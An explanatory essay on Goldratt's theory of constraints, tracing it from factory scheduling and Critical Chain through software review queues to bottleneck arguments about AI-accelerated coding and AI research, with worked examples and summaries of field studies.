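# Goldratt's theory of constraints and bottleneck arguments about AI progress

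## The factory: how Goldratt's method works and how well it has been tested

The theory of constraints is a management method that Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist, developed from the late 1970s onwards. It holds that very few resources, often only one, limit the output of a whole system, so improving anything else brings little. Goldratt first applied it to factories. The same reasoning has since spread to projects, software teams and, in recent years, forecasts about artificial intelligence. The argument about AI is that even if it greatly speeds up some parts of a job, the parts that stay slow will determine how much faster the whole job gets done.

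Goldratt used "constraint" for what most people would call a bottleneck. *Theory of constraints* (Blackstone, 2001) gives Goldratt's definition as "anything that limits the performance of a system relative to its goal". It may be a slow machine, a rule that keeps a machine idle, or a shortage of customers. Goldratt applied the word only to what limits the system at present, whereas mathematicians also apply it to what might be limiting under other circumstances.

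### From a chicken-coop plant to *The Goal*

In the late 1970s a neighbour who ran a chicken-coop plant asked Goldratt for help with scheduling. The program Goldratt wrote quickly tripled the plant's output, according to *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007), a history of the method. Goldratt turned the program into commercial software, and by 1985 about 100 companies had bought it for at least $2 million each.

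The schedules kept some workstations busy and left others idle for part of the day. Most American plants judged workers on their individual efficiency, so people with nothing scheduled made extra parts for stock, which disrupted the schedule. Goldratt attacked efficiency measures at industry meetings. Managers told him they agreed but mostly kept the measures. He then tried a novel, *The Goal* (1984), which he wrote with Jeff Cox largely to get workers at plants with the software to follow its schedules. It became a business best-seller.

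Alex Rogo, the hero of Goldratt's novel *The Goal*, manages a failing plant. He tells his mentor, Jonah, that new robots have raised productivity by 36%. According to James R. Martin, an emeritus professor who wrote a study guide to Goldratt's later work, Jonah asks whether the plant ships even one more product a day, whether Rogo has laid anyone off, and whether inventory has fallen. Rogo answers no each time. Jonah then correctly guesses that inventory is climbing and orders are going out late.

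Rogo works out why on a hike with a troop of scouts. The boys walk in single file, and the line stretches because the quick ones pull ahead while a slow boy named Herbie holds up everyone behind him. The troop arrives only when the last boy does, so walking faster at the front only lengthens the line. Rogo puts Herbie at the head, which keeps the troop together, and then shares out the contents of his heavy pack, which makes the whole troop faster. In a factory, the distance the last hiker has covered corresponds to output, and the distance between the first and last hikers corresponds to the half-finished goods in the plant. Rogo's robots, like the quick boys at the front, added half-finished goods without raising output.

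### The five focusing steps and drum-buffer-rope

Goldratt turned the lesson into a procedure, the five focusing steps. Before starting, a manager has to state the system's goal and choose a measure of it. Then:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Exploit it: get as much out of it as possible with what the plant already has, for instance by never letting it stand idle over lunch.
3. Subordinate everything else to it, so that the other stations supply what the constraint can use and no more.
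4. Elevate it by adding capacity, if the plant still needs more output.
5. If the constraint has moved, go back to the first step, and drop rules that made sense only under the old constraint.

Blackstone illustrates the steps with a line of six workstations that can make 10 widgets an hour for a market that buys 8. The market is the constraint, so making the line more efficient would be wasted effort, and running it at full speed would add two unsold widgets to the warehouse every hour. Hiring a salesperson raises demand to 12 an hour, which moves the constraint into the plant. The six stations can handle 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 widgets an hour, so station 4 limits the line to 10. Station 1 should then stand idle a third of the time, which lowers its measured efficiency to 67%. If a manager insists on 100%, parts that station 4 cannot process will pile up.

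In the same example, suppose the firm doubles the capacity of the constraint, station 4, from 10 to 20. Output rises by only 20%, to 12, because station 2 can process only 12 and the market will buy only 12. Doubling the capacity of any other station instead would not raise output.

Drum-buffer-rope is the scheduling method that goes with the steps. The drum is the constraint, which sets the pace for the rest of the plant. The buffer is a stock of work, measured in hours, kept in front of the constraint so that a breakdown upstream does not leave it idle. The rope is a signal from the constraint to the start of the line that lets in new material only as fast as the constraint uses it. A second buffer, of finished goods, protects delivery dates. The method works only if the other stations have spare capacity, because after a breakdown they must run faster than the constraint to refill the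 buffer. Goldratt therefore opposed the "balanced" plant, in which every station has the same capacity.

Mabin (2013) describes how Expozay, a clothing manufacturer, applied the steps. Its first constraint was printing. The firm borrowed workers from other departments, had the cutting room cut only to meet customer demand, and increased printing capacity with custom-made racks. The constraint then moved to sewing, and the firm went on to address inventory, marketing, the planning of cuts and quality. Sales rose 80% in three years while operating expenses held steady, and work in process fell from 30,000 to 4,000.

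### What to make: the P and Q example

The measure that Goldratt chose for firms is throughput, the rate at which the firm makes money through sales. A sale of $100 that uses up $30 of materials adds $70. Wages and rent stay out of the sum, because in the short run the firm pays them whatever it makes. (Goldratt did subtract a few other costs that come with each sale, such as commissions and transport.)

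A puzzle that Goldratt set in 1990 shows why this matters. The figures come from *The Haystack Syndrome* (Murphy 2003), a summary of the book of the same name. A plant makes two products. P sells for $90 and uses $45 of materials; Q sells for $100 and uses $40. Customers will take 100 units of P and 50 of Q a week, and the plant's fixed costs are $6,000 a week. If the plant could meet all this demand, its weekly throughput would be 100 × $45 + 50 × $60 = $7,500 and its profit $1,500. But one machine, B, spends 15 minutes on each P and 30 on each Q, so full demand would take 3,000 minutes of its time, and a working week has only 2,400.

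Something has to give, and most managers would favour Q. It has the higher price and the higher margin.

| Plan | Units of P | Units of Q | Throughput | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill demand for Q first | 60 | 50 | $5,700 | −$300 |
| Fill demand for P first | 100 | 30 | $6,300 | +$300 |

Q earns $60 for 30 minutes of the constraint, or $2 a minute, while P earns $3 a minute. When a single resource limits the plant, the right guide is throughput per minute of the constraint, not margin per unit.

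The same arithmetic shows how much an extra hour of machine time is worth. The better plan leaves demand for 20 units of Q unmet, so an extra hour on B, enough to make two of them, would add $120 to profit. An extra hour on a machine that already stands idle part of the week would add nothing. Ten extra hours on B would satisfy all demand and raise profit to the $1,500 of the quick calculation. Any further time on B would be worth nothing, because the market would then be the constraint.

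### The thinking processes

The five steps suit a plant where someone can walk the floor and see where work piles up. They help less when the constraint is a policy or an unwritten habit. For such cases Goldratt devised a set of diagrams called the thinking processes. Mabin's *Goldratt's "Theory of Constraints" Thinking Processes* organises them around three questions: what to change, what to change to, and how to cause the change.

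A current reality tree answers the first question. Its builders start with the symptoms that trouble them, such as late orders and growing stocks, and work down through the causes to a core problem, usually aiming for one that accounts for at least 70% of the symptoms. They test each proposed cause by predicting a further effect and checking for it. Jonah's guess about Rogo's stocks was a test of this kind. He reasoned that if managers were running the robots flat out for efficiency, parts must be accumulating somewhere, and they were.

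The tool for the second question is the evaporating cloud, a five-box diagram of a conflict that shows two opposing wants, the need behind each want, and the objective that both needs serve. It is used to find the assumption that makes the wants conflict. Goldratt's example, which Martin summarises, concerns batch sizes. The objective is a low cost per unit. The manager needs to spread the cost of setting up a machine over many units, and so wants large batches, but also needs to hold little stock, and so wants small ones.

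The textbook answer, which dates from about 1915, balances set-up costs against storage costs. If a firm sells *D* units a year, pays *S* for each set-up and pays *h* to hold one unit for a year, then batches of size *Q* cost it *SD*/*Q* a year in set-ups and *hQ*/2 in storage. The total is lowest when *Q* = √(2*SD*/*h*). With sales of 10,000 units a year, set-ups at $200 each and storage at $4 per unit per year, the best batch is 1,000 units and the two costs total $4,000 a year.

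Goldratt objected that the formula treats *S*, the cost of a set-up, as fixed. This is the hidden assumption in the cloud, because the need to keep set-up costs down leads to large batches only if each set-up has a fixed cost. Just-in-time production, the Japanese approach in which each station makes only what the next one calls for, had already shown that a plant can cut that cost a great deal. If a set-up in the example cost $2, the best batch would shrink to 100 units, at a yearly cost of $400. A trade-off would remain, since the formula still has a minimum, but it would be a tenth of its former size and too small to matter much.

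The same cloud also rests on the assumption that a batch must move through the plant in one piece. Youngman (2009), in *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)*, takes a job with four operations of four hours each. If every operation waits for the whole batch, the job takes 16 hours. If workers pass the batch on in halves, it takes 10 hours, and in quarters 7, with no extra set-ups in either case.

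The analyst then draws a future reality tree to check whether the proposed change would remove the symptoms without causing new ones. Two more diagrams address the third question, how to cause the change. A prerequisite tree shows the obstacles, and a transition tree shows the actions that overcome them.

### Evidence from factories

Mabin and Balderstone (2003), in *The performance of the theory of constraints methodology*, analysed published results from more than 80 applications and found significant operational and financial gains. Watson and colleagues quote the averages from Mabin and Balderstone's 2000 review. The time from order to delivery fell by 70% and inventory by 49%, each across 32 observations. Throughput or revenue rose by 63% in a sample of 22, excluding one firm that reported a 600% gain.

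Mabin and Balderstone also searched extensively for failures and found no report of one. But firms and consultants tend to write up their successes, and a plant manager whose scheduling project collapsed has little reason to publish. Failures did occur. Watson and colleagues report that several plants had trouble with Goldratt's original software. The confectioner M&M Mars sued the company that sold it after an installation failed, and the two sides settled. The software is distinct from the five steps, but the episode suggests that the survey found no failures because they went unpublished. The averages therefore describe firms that succeeded and reported it, not what a firm should expect if it adopts the method. Nor do such before-and-after figures show how the same firms would have done without it. Balderstone (1999), in *Examining the theory of constraints*, a thesis built on the same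 kind of case survey, concedes that the samples were only moderate in size because firms reported their results so inconsistently.

Simulation avoids the selection problem because a researcher can run the same model factory under different rules and compare the results. Watson and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the method, state early in their history that rigorous tests have shown it to beat just-in-time and other rivals, but the studies they list later disagree. In Cook's 1994 simulation of a line with bottlenecks, Goldratt's method produced more output with less inventory than just-in-time. Lea and Min, who compared accounting systems within the two kinds of plant in 2003, found the reverse, with Goldratt's method producing less output with more inventory. Chakravorty and Atwater compared designs for a serial production line in 1996 and found that Goldratt's method did better when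 inventory was scarce, while just-in-time did better once there was enough inventory to absorb the variation. Watson and colleagues blame loose definitions of what counts as a theory-of-constraints plant, and admit that a reader cannot tell whether the two systems differ in practice. Even a clear result would cover only the scheduling rule, because simulated workers do not build parts for stock to protect their appraisals, which was the problem that led to *The Goal*.

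Few factories took the method up. A 2003 census of American manufacturers, cited by Watson and colleagues, found that under 5% of plants used it to drive improvement, and only one of the 42 plants that did reported having finished implementing it. Academic interest has held up better. Ikeziri, Souza and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of constraints*, counted 1,009 journal articles since 1984, most often about production, but they mapped the literature and did not run a new test of results. Kim, Mabin and Davies (2008), in *The theory of constraints thinking processes*, observe that practitioners rather than academics have led most of the theory's development. When Watson and colleagues wrote, researchers had not established even whether the thinking processes' diagrams are reliable, meaning whether two teams facing the same problem would draw the same tree.

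### Objections to the theory

Goldratt's rule from the P and Q example ranks products by throughput per unit of constraint time. Linhares (2009), in *Theory of constraints and the combinatorial complexity of the product-mix decision*, proved that this ranking can give the wrong answer when a plant must make whole units. Suppose the constraint has 10 hours. One product takes 6 hours and earns 66, or 11 an hour. Another takes 5 hours and earns 50, or 10 an hour. The rule picks the first product, which leaves 4 hours, too few for another unit of either, so the plant earns 66. Two units of the second would have earned 100. The second product has both the lower margin and the lower earnings per hour, so the accountant's rule and Goldratt's rule both pick the wrong product. Linhares also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is both quick and always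 right.

The size of this loss depends on how much each unit is worth. With one constraint, the rule loses less than the value of one unit of whichever product no longer fits. For P and Q, that is at most $60 a week, and the actual loss is zero because the minutes divide evenly. A shipyard choosing between two hulls could lose more, because each hull is worth so much.

Watson and colleagues report that defenders of the method generally answer such criticism by saying that Goldratt's techniques aim for feasible, good schedules, whereas optimal schedules rely on assumptions that fail as soon as a machine breaks down. For most factories, that is a fair reply to Linhares. It is a weaker reply to Trietsch (2004), who argues in *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)* that Goldratt himself did not take variation seriously enough.

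Trietsch starts from the fact that capacities fluctuate. A machine jams one week and a supplier is late the next, so the constraint moves from one resource to another faster than any manager can work through the five steps. These fluctuations also reduce output in a way that no single constraint can explain. In one of his models, two resources each have an average capacity of 100 units, but the system delivers about 88 because output in each period is limited by whichever resource has less capacity at the time.

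Trietsch then uses this to criticize drum-buffer-rope. The rope runs from the constraint back to the start of the line, so if a station *after* the constraint slows down, nothing stops unfinished work from piling up in front of it. On the hike, it is as if a boy behind Herbie twisted his ankle and the troop walked on without him. Trietsch recommends tying the rope to the last station, regardless of which station is slow.

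Another objection is that Goldratt's method contradicts itself. He forbade balanced plants, yet repeating his fourth step eventually produces one, because each round brings the slowest resource closer to the capacity of the rest. In Blackstone's line, raising station 4 to 12 an hour makes it level with station 2, so Blackstone advises buying capacity for station 2 as well, to keep the constraint where management wants it. Trietsch thinks that such protection can cost more than it brings in. If jobs reach a station at random, at the same average rate as it can process them, keeping it busy 95% of the time requires room for 19 jobs, 99% requires room for 99, and 99.9% requires room for 999. He proposes instead that each resource should be the constraint for a share of the time roughly equal to its share of the system's value, so that expensive machines limit output more often than cheap ones.

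Trietsch also holds that earlier academic work already contained nearly all the main ideas attributed to Goldratt, and that Goldratt gets more academic credit than he deserves. For example, researchers were discussing how to move work in part-batches some years before Goldratt's software went on sale. *On the Optimality of Sub-Batch Sizes for a Multi-Stage EPQ Model*, in *Management Science*, was part of an exchange in 1975 and 1976 over how many sub-batches to split a lot into. Goldratt acknowledged at least one earlier source, Henry Ford. In his article *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, he credits Ford with limiting the space for stock between work centres, which forced workers to stop when it was full and so did away with local efficiency as a target.

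Still, Trietsch teaches much of the method, has used it as a consultant, and grants that it often brings major successes. He explains these successes by saying that the users don't follow the method to the letter. Two plant managers he advised, for example, were accredited Goldratt associates, yet both had tied the rope to the end of the line.

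## Project and software teams: Critical Chain, The Phoenix Project and AI coding

In 1997 Goldratt published *Critical Chain*, a novel that applied the theory of constraints to projects, such as designing a product or putting up a building. Unlike a factory's daily operations, a project's tasks mostly happen once, and nobody knows beforehand how long each will take. Goldratt claimed that people allow more than enough time for this uncertainty and then waste the extra time.

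### Why projects run late despite padded estimates

People tend to pad their estimates because they remember the jobs that went wrong. Herroelen and Leus (2000), in *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling*, explain that planners commonly use durations with an 80–90% chance of being met, whereas Goldratt wanted a 50% chance. Grant and Gergely (2012), in *Critical chain project management*, a review of 38 journal articles, list two more of Goldratt's reasons for the padding: each level of management adds its own margin, and staff inflate their figures because they expect their superiors to cut every estimate.

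With so much time to spare, most tasks should finish early, but they don't, and Goldratt blamed people's habits. People who know they have time start late, so they have no margin left when a problem turns up. Others let the work expand to fill the time allowed (Parkinson's law). People who finish early may keep polishing, so delays carry over to later tasks but the time saved does not. Delays also build up where parallel tasks meet. If a step needs the results of three independent tasks, each with an even chance of finishing on time, it has only a one in eight chance of starting on time.

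Goldratt called multitasking "the biggest killer of lead time". Suppose an engineer has three jobs of ten days each. If the engineer does them one after another, they finish on days 10, 20 and 30. If the engineer switches between them every day to keep three managers happy, the jobs finish on days 28, 29 and 30. No job finishes sooner and two finish much later, even if switching takes no time.

### Cutting the estimates and pooling the safety time

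Goldratt's remedy starts with the project's constraint, which he calls the critical chain. This is the longest sequence of tasks in which each has to wait for the previous one to produce a result or free up a person or machine. The planner cuts the time allowed for each task on the chain to an estimate with a 50% chance of being met, drops the deadlines for individual tasks, and puts part of the time saved into a project buffer at the end.

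Five sequential tasks estimated at 10 days each make a 50-day plan. The usual Critical Chain rule halves the estimates to 25 days and adds half of the 25 days saved as a shared buffer, making a 37.5-day plan. A practitioner's blog post, *project management critical chain* (2011), points out that a plan 75% as long as the original "proves nothing about project execution". The important question is whether a shared 12.5-day buffer can protect the project as well as 25 days split among the tasks.

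There is a statistical reason to think it can, since tasks that finish early partly offset those that overrun. If delays are independent, the protection a chain needs grows with the square root of the number of tasks. A more careful version of the method therefore squares the margin cut from each task, adds up the squares and takes the square root. For the five tasks, this gives √(5 × 5²), or about 11 days, close to the 12.5 of the simple rule.

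Managers place smaller feeding buffers wherever a side branch joins the critical chain, so that a late branch does not delay the chain. During the project, they compare the share of the project buffer used with the share of the work finished, and step in when the buffer is shrinking too fast. A firm with several projects staggers them to fit the capacity of its busiest shared resource, which sets the pace as the drum does in Goldratt's factories.

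### The critics' case

The half-size buffer rule works less well on long projects. Herroelen and Leus note that the buffer grows in proportion to the chain, so a two-year project could end up with a year-long buffer. For 20 of the five-day tasks, the rule sets aside 50 days and the square-root formula only 22. But the formula can set too small a buffer, because it assumes that tasks run late independently, and one faulty specification could delay them all. Herroelen, Leus and Demeulemeester (2001), in *Critical Chain Project Scheduling*, cite an experiment on a standard set of projects with 7 to 50 tasks, in which the half-size rule could seriously overestimate the buffer.

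A buffer cannot repair a poor schedule either. Herroelen and colleagues ran one small project through several scheduling programs. The best schedule lasted 7 periods, an add-in built for critical chain planning produced one of 8, and Microsoft Project produced one of 9. The programs also disagreed about which tasks formed the critical chain. With a buffer half as long as the schedule, a firm would have promised delivery in 11, 12 or 14 periods. Goldratt had played the problem down. He argued that the choice of schedule would affect the project by less than half the buffer, so planners could cut a strip of paper for each task and move the strips around until nothing clashed. Here the effect was about half the buffer, which could be enough to lose a contract.

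Lechler, Ronen and Stohr (2005), in *Critical Chain*, answer that the method is meant to produce a plan that is good enough rather than optimal, because real projects are too complex and uncertain to optimize. Goldratt's defenders said much the same about his factory schedules. The reply is reasonable for the starting plan but less so once work begins, because the longest chain can then change and the method's advocates advise against rescheduling often. A manager who keeps guarding the original chain may then be protecting the wrong tasks.

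In *A critical look at critical chain project management* (2003), Raz, Barnes and Dvir questioned the method's assumptions about how workers behave. According to Grant and Gergely's summary, they objected that nobody has shown scientifically that all workers pad their estimates and then use up the time, and they asked how workers will respond when managers take their margin away. An obvious response is to pad more. If everyone in the example quotes 20 days where they used to quote 10, the plan with its buffer lasts 75 days. TOCICO, a certification body for Goldratt's methods, describes a safeguard in which managers ask for an estimate that workers have an even chance of meeting, and do not hold anyone to it. This works only as long as workers believe they won't be held to the estimate.

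Tests of the method have given mixed results. Grant and Gergely describe a simulation by Budd and Cooper in which critical chain, properly applied, saved significant time compared with the traditional critical path method. But when Cohen and colleagues simulated several projects at once, other ways of controlling the work did about as well as Goldratt's buffers and sometimes better.

Companies report many successes with Critical Chain. In a 1999 interview with Cabanis-Brewin, *So...so what??*, Goldratt mentioned over 1,000 case studies and a Boeing project that had looked beyond rescue and then finished a week early and 4% under budget. But he also said that a trial on one project proves little, because any project with its own dedicated staff is likely to finish early. That objection applies to many of the success stories. *Teaching Critical Chain Project Management*, a survey of the debate,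 bases its case for teaching the method to business students on the critical thinking it prompts "rather than on formal scientific proof of its merit". The advice to limit multitasking and to pool safety time has the firmest basis, since both follow from simple arithmetic. Herroelen and Leus point out that neither idea was new.

### *The Phoenix Project*

*The Phoenix Project* (2013), a novel by Gene Kim, Kevin Behr and George Spafford, applied the theory to software operations, the work of keeping a company's computer systems running. Its plot follows *The Goal*. Bill Palmer unexpectedly takes charge of IT operations at a car-parts company whose most important software project, Phoenix, is badly late. A mentor named Erik takes Palmer to the company's factory and teaches him to see IT work as a flow of jobs through a plant.

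The constraint turns out to be an engineer called Brent, the only person who understands the connections between many of the systems. Colleagues need him for every project and every outage, so they interrupt him all day. Because he fixes problems from memory, nobody else learns how, and he has to fix the next failure too.

Palmer's team protects Brent's time by sending requests to other engineers, who consult him only when they are stuck and write down what he tells them. It also freezes most other projects, so less work reaches him. As the notes accumulate, other people can do more of the work that only Brent could do before. In Goldratt's terms, the team exploits the constraint, subordinates other work to it and then elevates it.

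Erik also tells Palmer that the wait for a person's help equals the share of time they are busy divided by the share they are idle. A request to someone who is busy half the time waits one unit of time, while a request to someone who is busy 90% of the time waits nine. Trietsch's figures for queues at a busy machine follow the same formula. As fiction, the novel isn't evidence that the cure works, but many software teams learned from it to look for bottlenecks like Brent.

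### AI coding and the review queue

At most software firms, a programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it goes into the product. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a day and can review 12. AI tools then raise the number written to 20 a day. Output rises only to 12, as it did when Blackstone's factory doubled the capacity of its slowest station, and the backlog grows by 8 changes a day. After 20 working days, 160 changes are waiting, and a new one will spend about 13 days in the queue.

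Goldratt's first step, identifying the constraint, is easy here because the queue is in front of the reviewers. The second step, exploiting the constraint, means wasting none of the reviewers' time. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's guide, advises teams to reject changes submitted without a stated purpose and test results, keep each change small, and save careful human reading for code where a mistake would do serious harm. The third step, subordinating everything else to the constraint, means writing no more than 12 changes a day, even if the AI tools then stand idle. A firm that has just told its staff to use AI as much as possible may find this as hard to accept as Goldratt's plant managers did.

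A team may be able to elevate the constraint without hiring anyone. Suppose it has ten writers, who each produce two changes a day with AI, and two reviewers, who each handle six. If one writer moves to reviewing, the team can write and review 18 changes a day instead of 12, so output rises by half. The fifth step is to look for the next constraint, which may be testing or deciding what to build.

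Amdahl's law is a similar warning about whole jobs. The part of a job that stays at its old speed limits how much faster the whole job can get. Dubach estimates in a blog post on AI and productivity that writing code makes up 25–35% of software development. If it is 30%, doubling the speed of writing code makes the whole job 1/(0.7 + 0.3/2) = 1.18 times as fast, and even instant code would make it only 1.43 times as fast. The law assumes that people spend the time they save on the remaining work. If they write more code instead, the queue of code waiting for later steps grows.

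### What field studies found

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They then measured the change at each stage of production, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions of a program. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

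| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Added together, the tools raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the study counts the effect of autonomous agents on releases as zero. It does so because agents cannot publish a release themselves, but their code may well end up in one. Without those agents, the figures are about 140% and 30%, which is still a wide gap. The researchers also did not assign the tools at random, and people often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. Developers who took up Docker, a tool without AI,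 also made 23% more commits, so part of the measured gain may not come from AI.

Demirer and colleagues then fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review, as in the queue example. Their estimate, from the autocomplete data, was 0.25. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stays the same, output there rises by a factor of

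(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code thus raises the next stage's output by 43%, and unlimited code raises it by 59%. Over all five later stages, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents have already raised them by 20%, which the paper attributes to agents also helping people with the later stages, where autocomplete does nothing. The 9% ceiling therefore applies to a tool that only writes code, and it should rise as AI takes on more of the later stages. The model is also very simple, with two numbers fitted to a handful of data points.

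*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical request also grew larger. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was a gain of 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though the researchers think these understate an effect that grows with use.

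The load on each reviewer doubled, because the company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Output still rose past the old review capacity, unlike in the queue example, because the company changed how it reviewed. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. Goldratt counted rules among the possible constraints, and this company was able to relax the expectation that a person reads every change.

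The doubling at this company is compatible with the small rise in releases on GitHub. A pull request is an intermediate product, and He and colleagues did not measure the added code's value to customers. Revert rates also miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was only 12% and not statistically significant.

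Data from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, look worse. Faros tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. According to Osmani, who warns that Faros has a commercial interest, median review time rose by 441.5%, the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. The rise in incidents conflicts with the steady revert rate that He and colleagues found, although incidents and reverts are different measures. The independent study deserves more weight because of its method, but it covers only one firm.

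### Can AI clear the queue, and is there only one?

If AI can review code as well as write it, the queue in the example may be temporary. Anthropic, an AI company, has found human code review to be a bottleneck. Osmani reports that an AI review tool there raised the share of the company's pull requests that get a substantive review from 16% to 54%. This too is vendor data, since Anthropic sells the tool. Osmani also describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places, 93.4% of which were flagged by only one of the four tools. Either each tool misses most of what the others find, or many of the flags are false alarms. Osmani thinks a person still has to judge whether a change is worth making, and that AI review speeds up this judgment much less.

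John Cutler argues in *TBM 427*, a newsletter post on product development, that product work rarely has a single bottleneck. Teams have to sense what customers need, decide, coordinate and learn, and the limits on these activities interact, so removing one does not speed up everything else. The GitHub figures partly support him. The gain from autocomplete shrinks at most of the stages, and most sharply right after the code is written, whereas a single bottleneck would leave the gain intact through every earlier stage and then stop it. The pattern looks more like limited human effort at many points than like a single bottleneck such as Brent.

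Some of the gain from AI is lost even when no work is waiting in a queue. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Both figures may be too high, since developers in an earlier METR study overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points.

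Software can also run short of users, which is a market constraint in Goldratt's terms. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no attention left for them; the data don't show which. Cutler adds that a company held back only by coding should worry, because AI removes that constraint for its competitors too.

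## AI laboratories: can bottlenecks stop AI from accelerating AI research?

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, which helps them build better models. If the better models speed up this work again, progress could become self-reinforcing. Sceptics raised bottleneck arguments against this idea years before AI could do much of the work. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because the further scientists get in understanding something like the brain, the more specialised knowledge the next step takes. In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better research tools. He said it still advances at a roughly linear pace, despite exponential growth in the effort that goes into it, because when one part of a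 system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

One reply is that people have always done most of the work in such feedback loops. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, grant that better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but argue that AI may differ because it can take over an ever larger share of the work of building its successor. How much this speeds up research depends on which parts of the work AI doesn't speed up.

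### Eight times as much code

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. As of May, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold rise in output, which the company also considers somewhat too high.

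Besides the shortage of human review mentioned earlier, Anthropic now has more ideas from its staff than it can pursue. The report explains such bottlenecks with Amdahl's law, which the previous section applied to coding. In general form, if a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast.

Suppose a research project lasts 100 days, with 55 days of work by researchers and 45 days of waiting for computers to finish experiments. If AI makes the researchers four times as fast, their work takes about 14 days and the whole project about 59, making the project 1.70 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would still wait 45 days, so the project could become at most about 2.2 times as fast.

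### From Amdahl's law to the elasticity of substitution

The calculation assumes that the project needs the same 45 days of experiments however much thought goes into it. Researchers with more time might design smaller experiments, or stop hopeless ones early. Economists describe such trade-offs with a more general formula. Suppose researchers work *L* times as fast and the lab has *K* times as much experimental compute, meaning computing power for testing research ideas. Research then goes

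(*w* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

times as fast. Here *w* is the weight of labour, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and with compute fixed (*K* = 1) the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The formula for code on GitHub in the previous section is the same one with an elasticity of 0.25.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). With those weights and fixed compute, the speed-ups are:

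| Elasticity | Researchers 4 times as fast | Researchers 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.70 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| About 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | 1.95 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 45 | none |

When researchers work four times as fast, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 only increases the speed-up from 1.70 to 2.14. The difference is much larger when AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold. The modest gains that labs see today are therefore weak evidence of how much compute would limit progress later.

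Greenblatt thinks an elasticity near 1 is about right for increases of up to 30-fold, and rounds the research speedup from a fourfold gain to 2.15. About a third of AI progress comes from using more compute in training, which faster research does not speed up. Overall progress would therefore be roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). The weights are guesswork, and Greenblatt also finds labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make research 1.5 or 2.6 times as fast.

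He also doubts that the fourfold gain is real. He guessed that AI helped Anthropic about as much as if its staff did everything, including meetings, 1.55 times as fast. By the same formula, that would speed up AI progress by less than 20%.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code to estimate this elasticity at 0.5 or more, at least double the estimate from GitHub. Suppose Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their code output, because they would have had only twice as much time for the other work. An eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck between coding and the rest of a researcher's job, provided the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa guesses that AI coding tools have made researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

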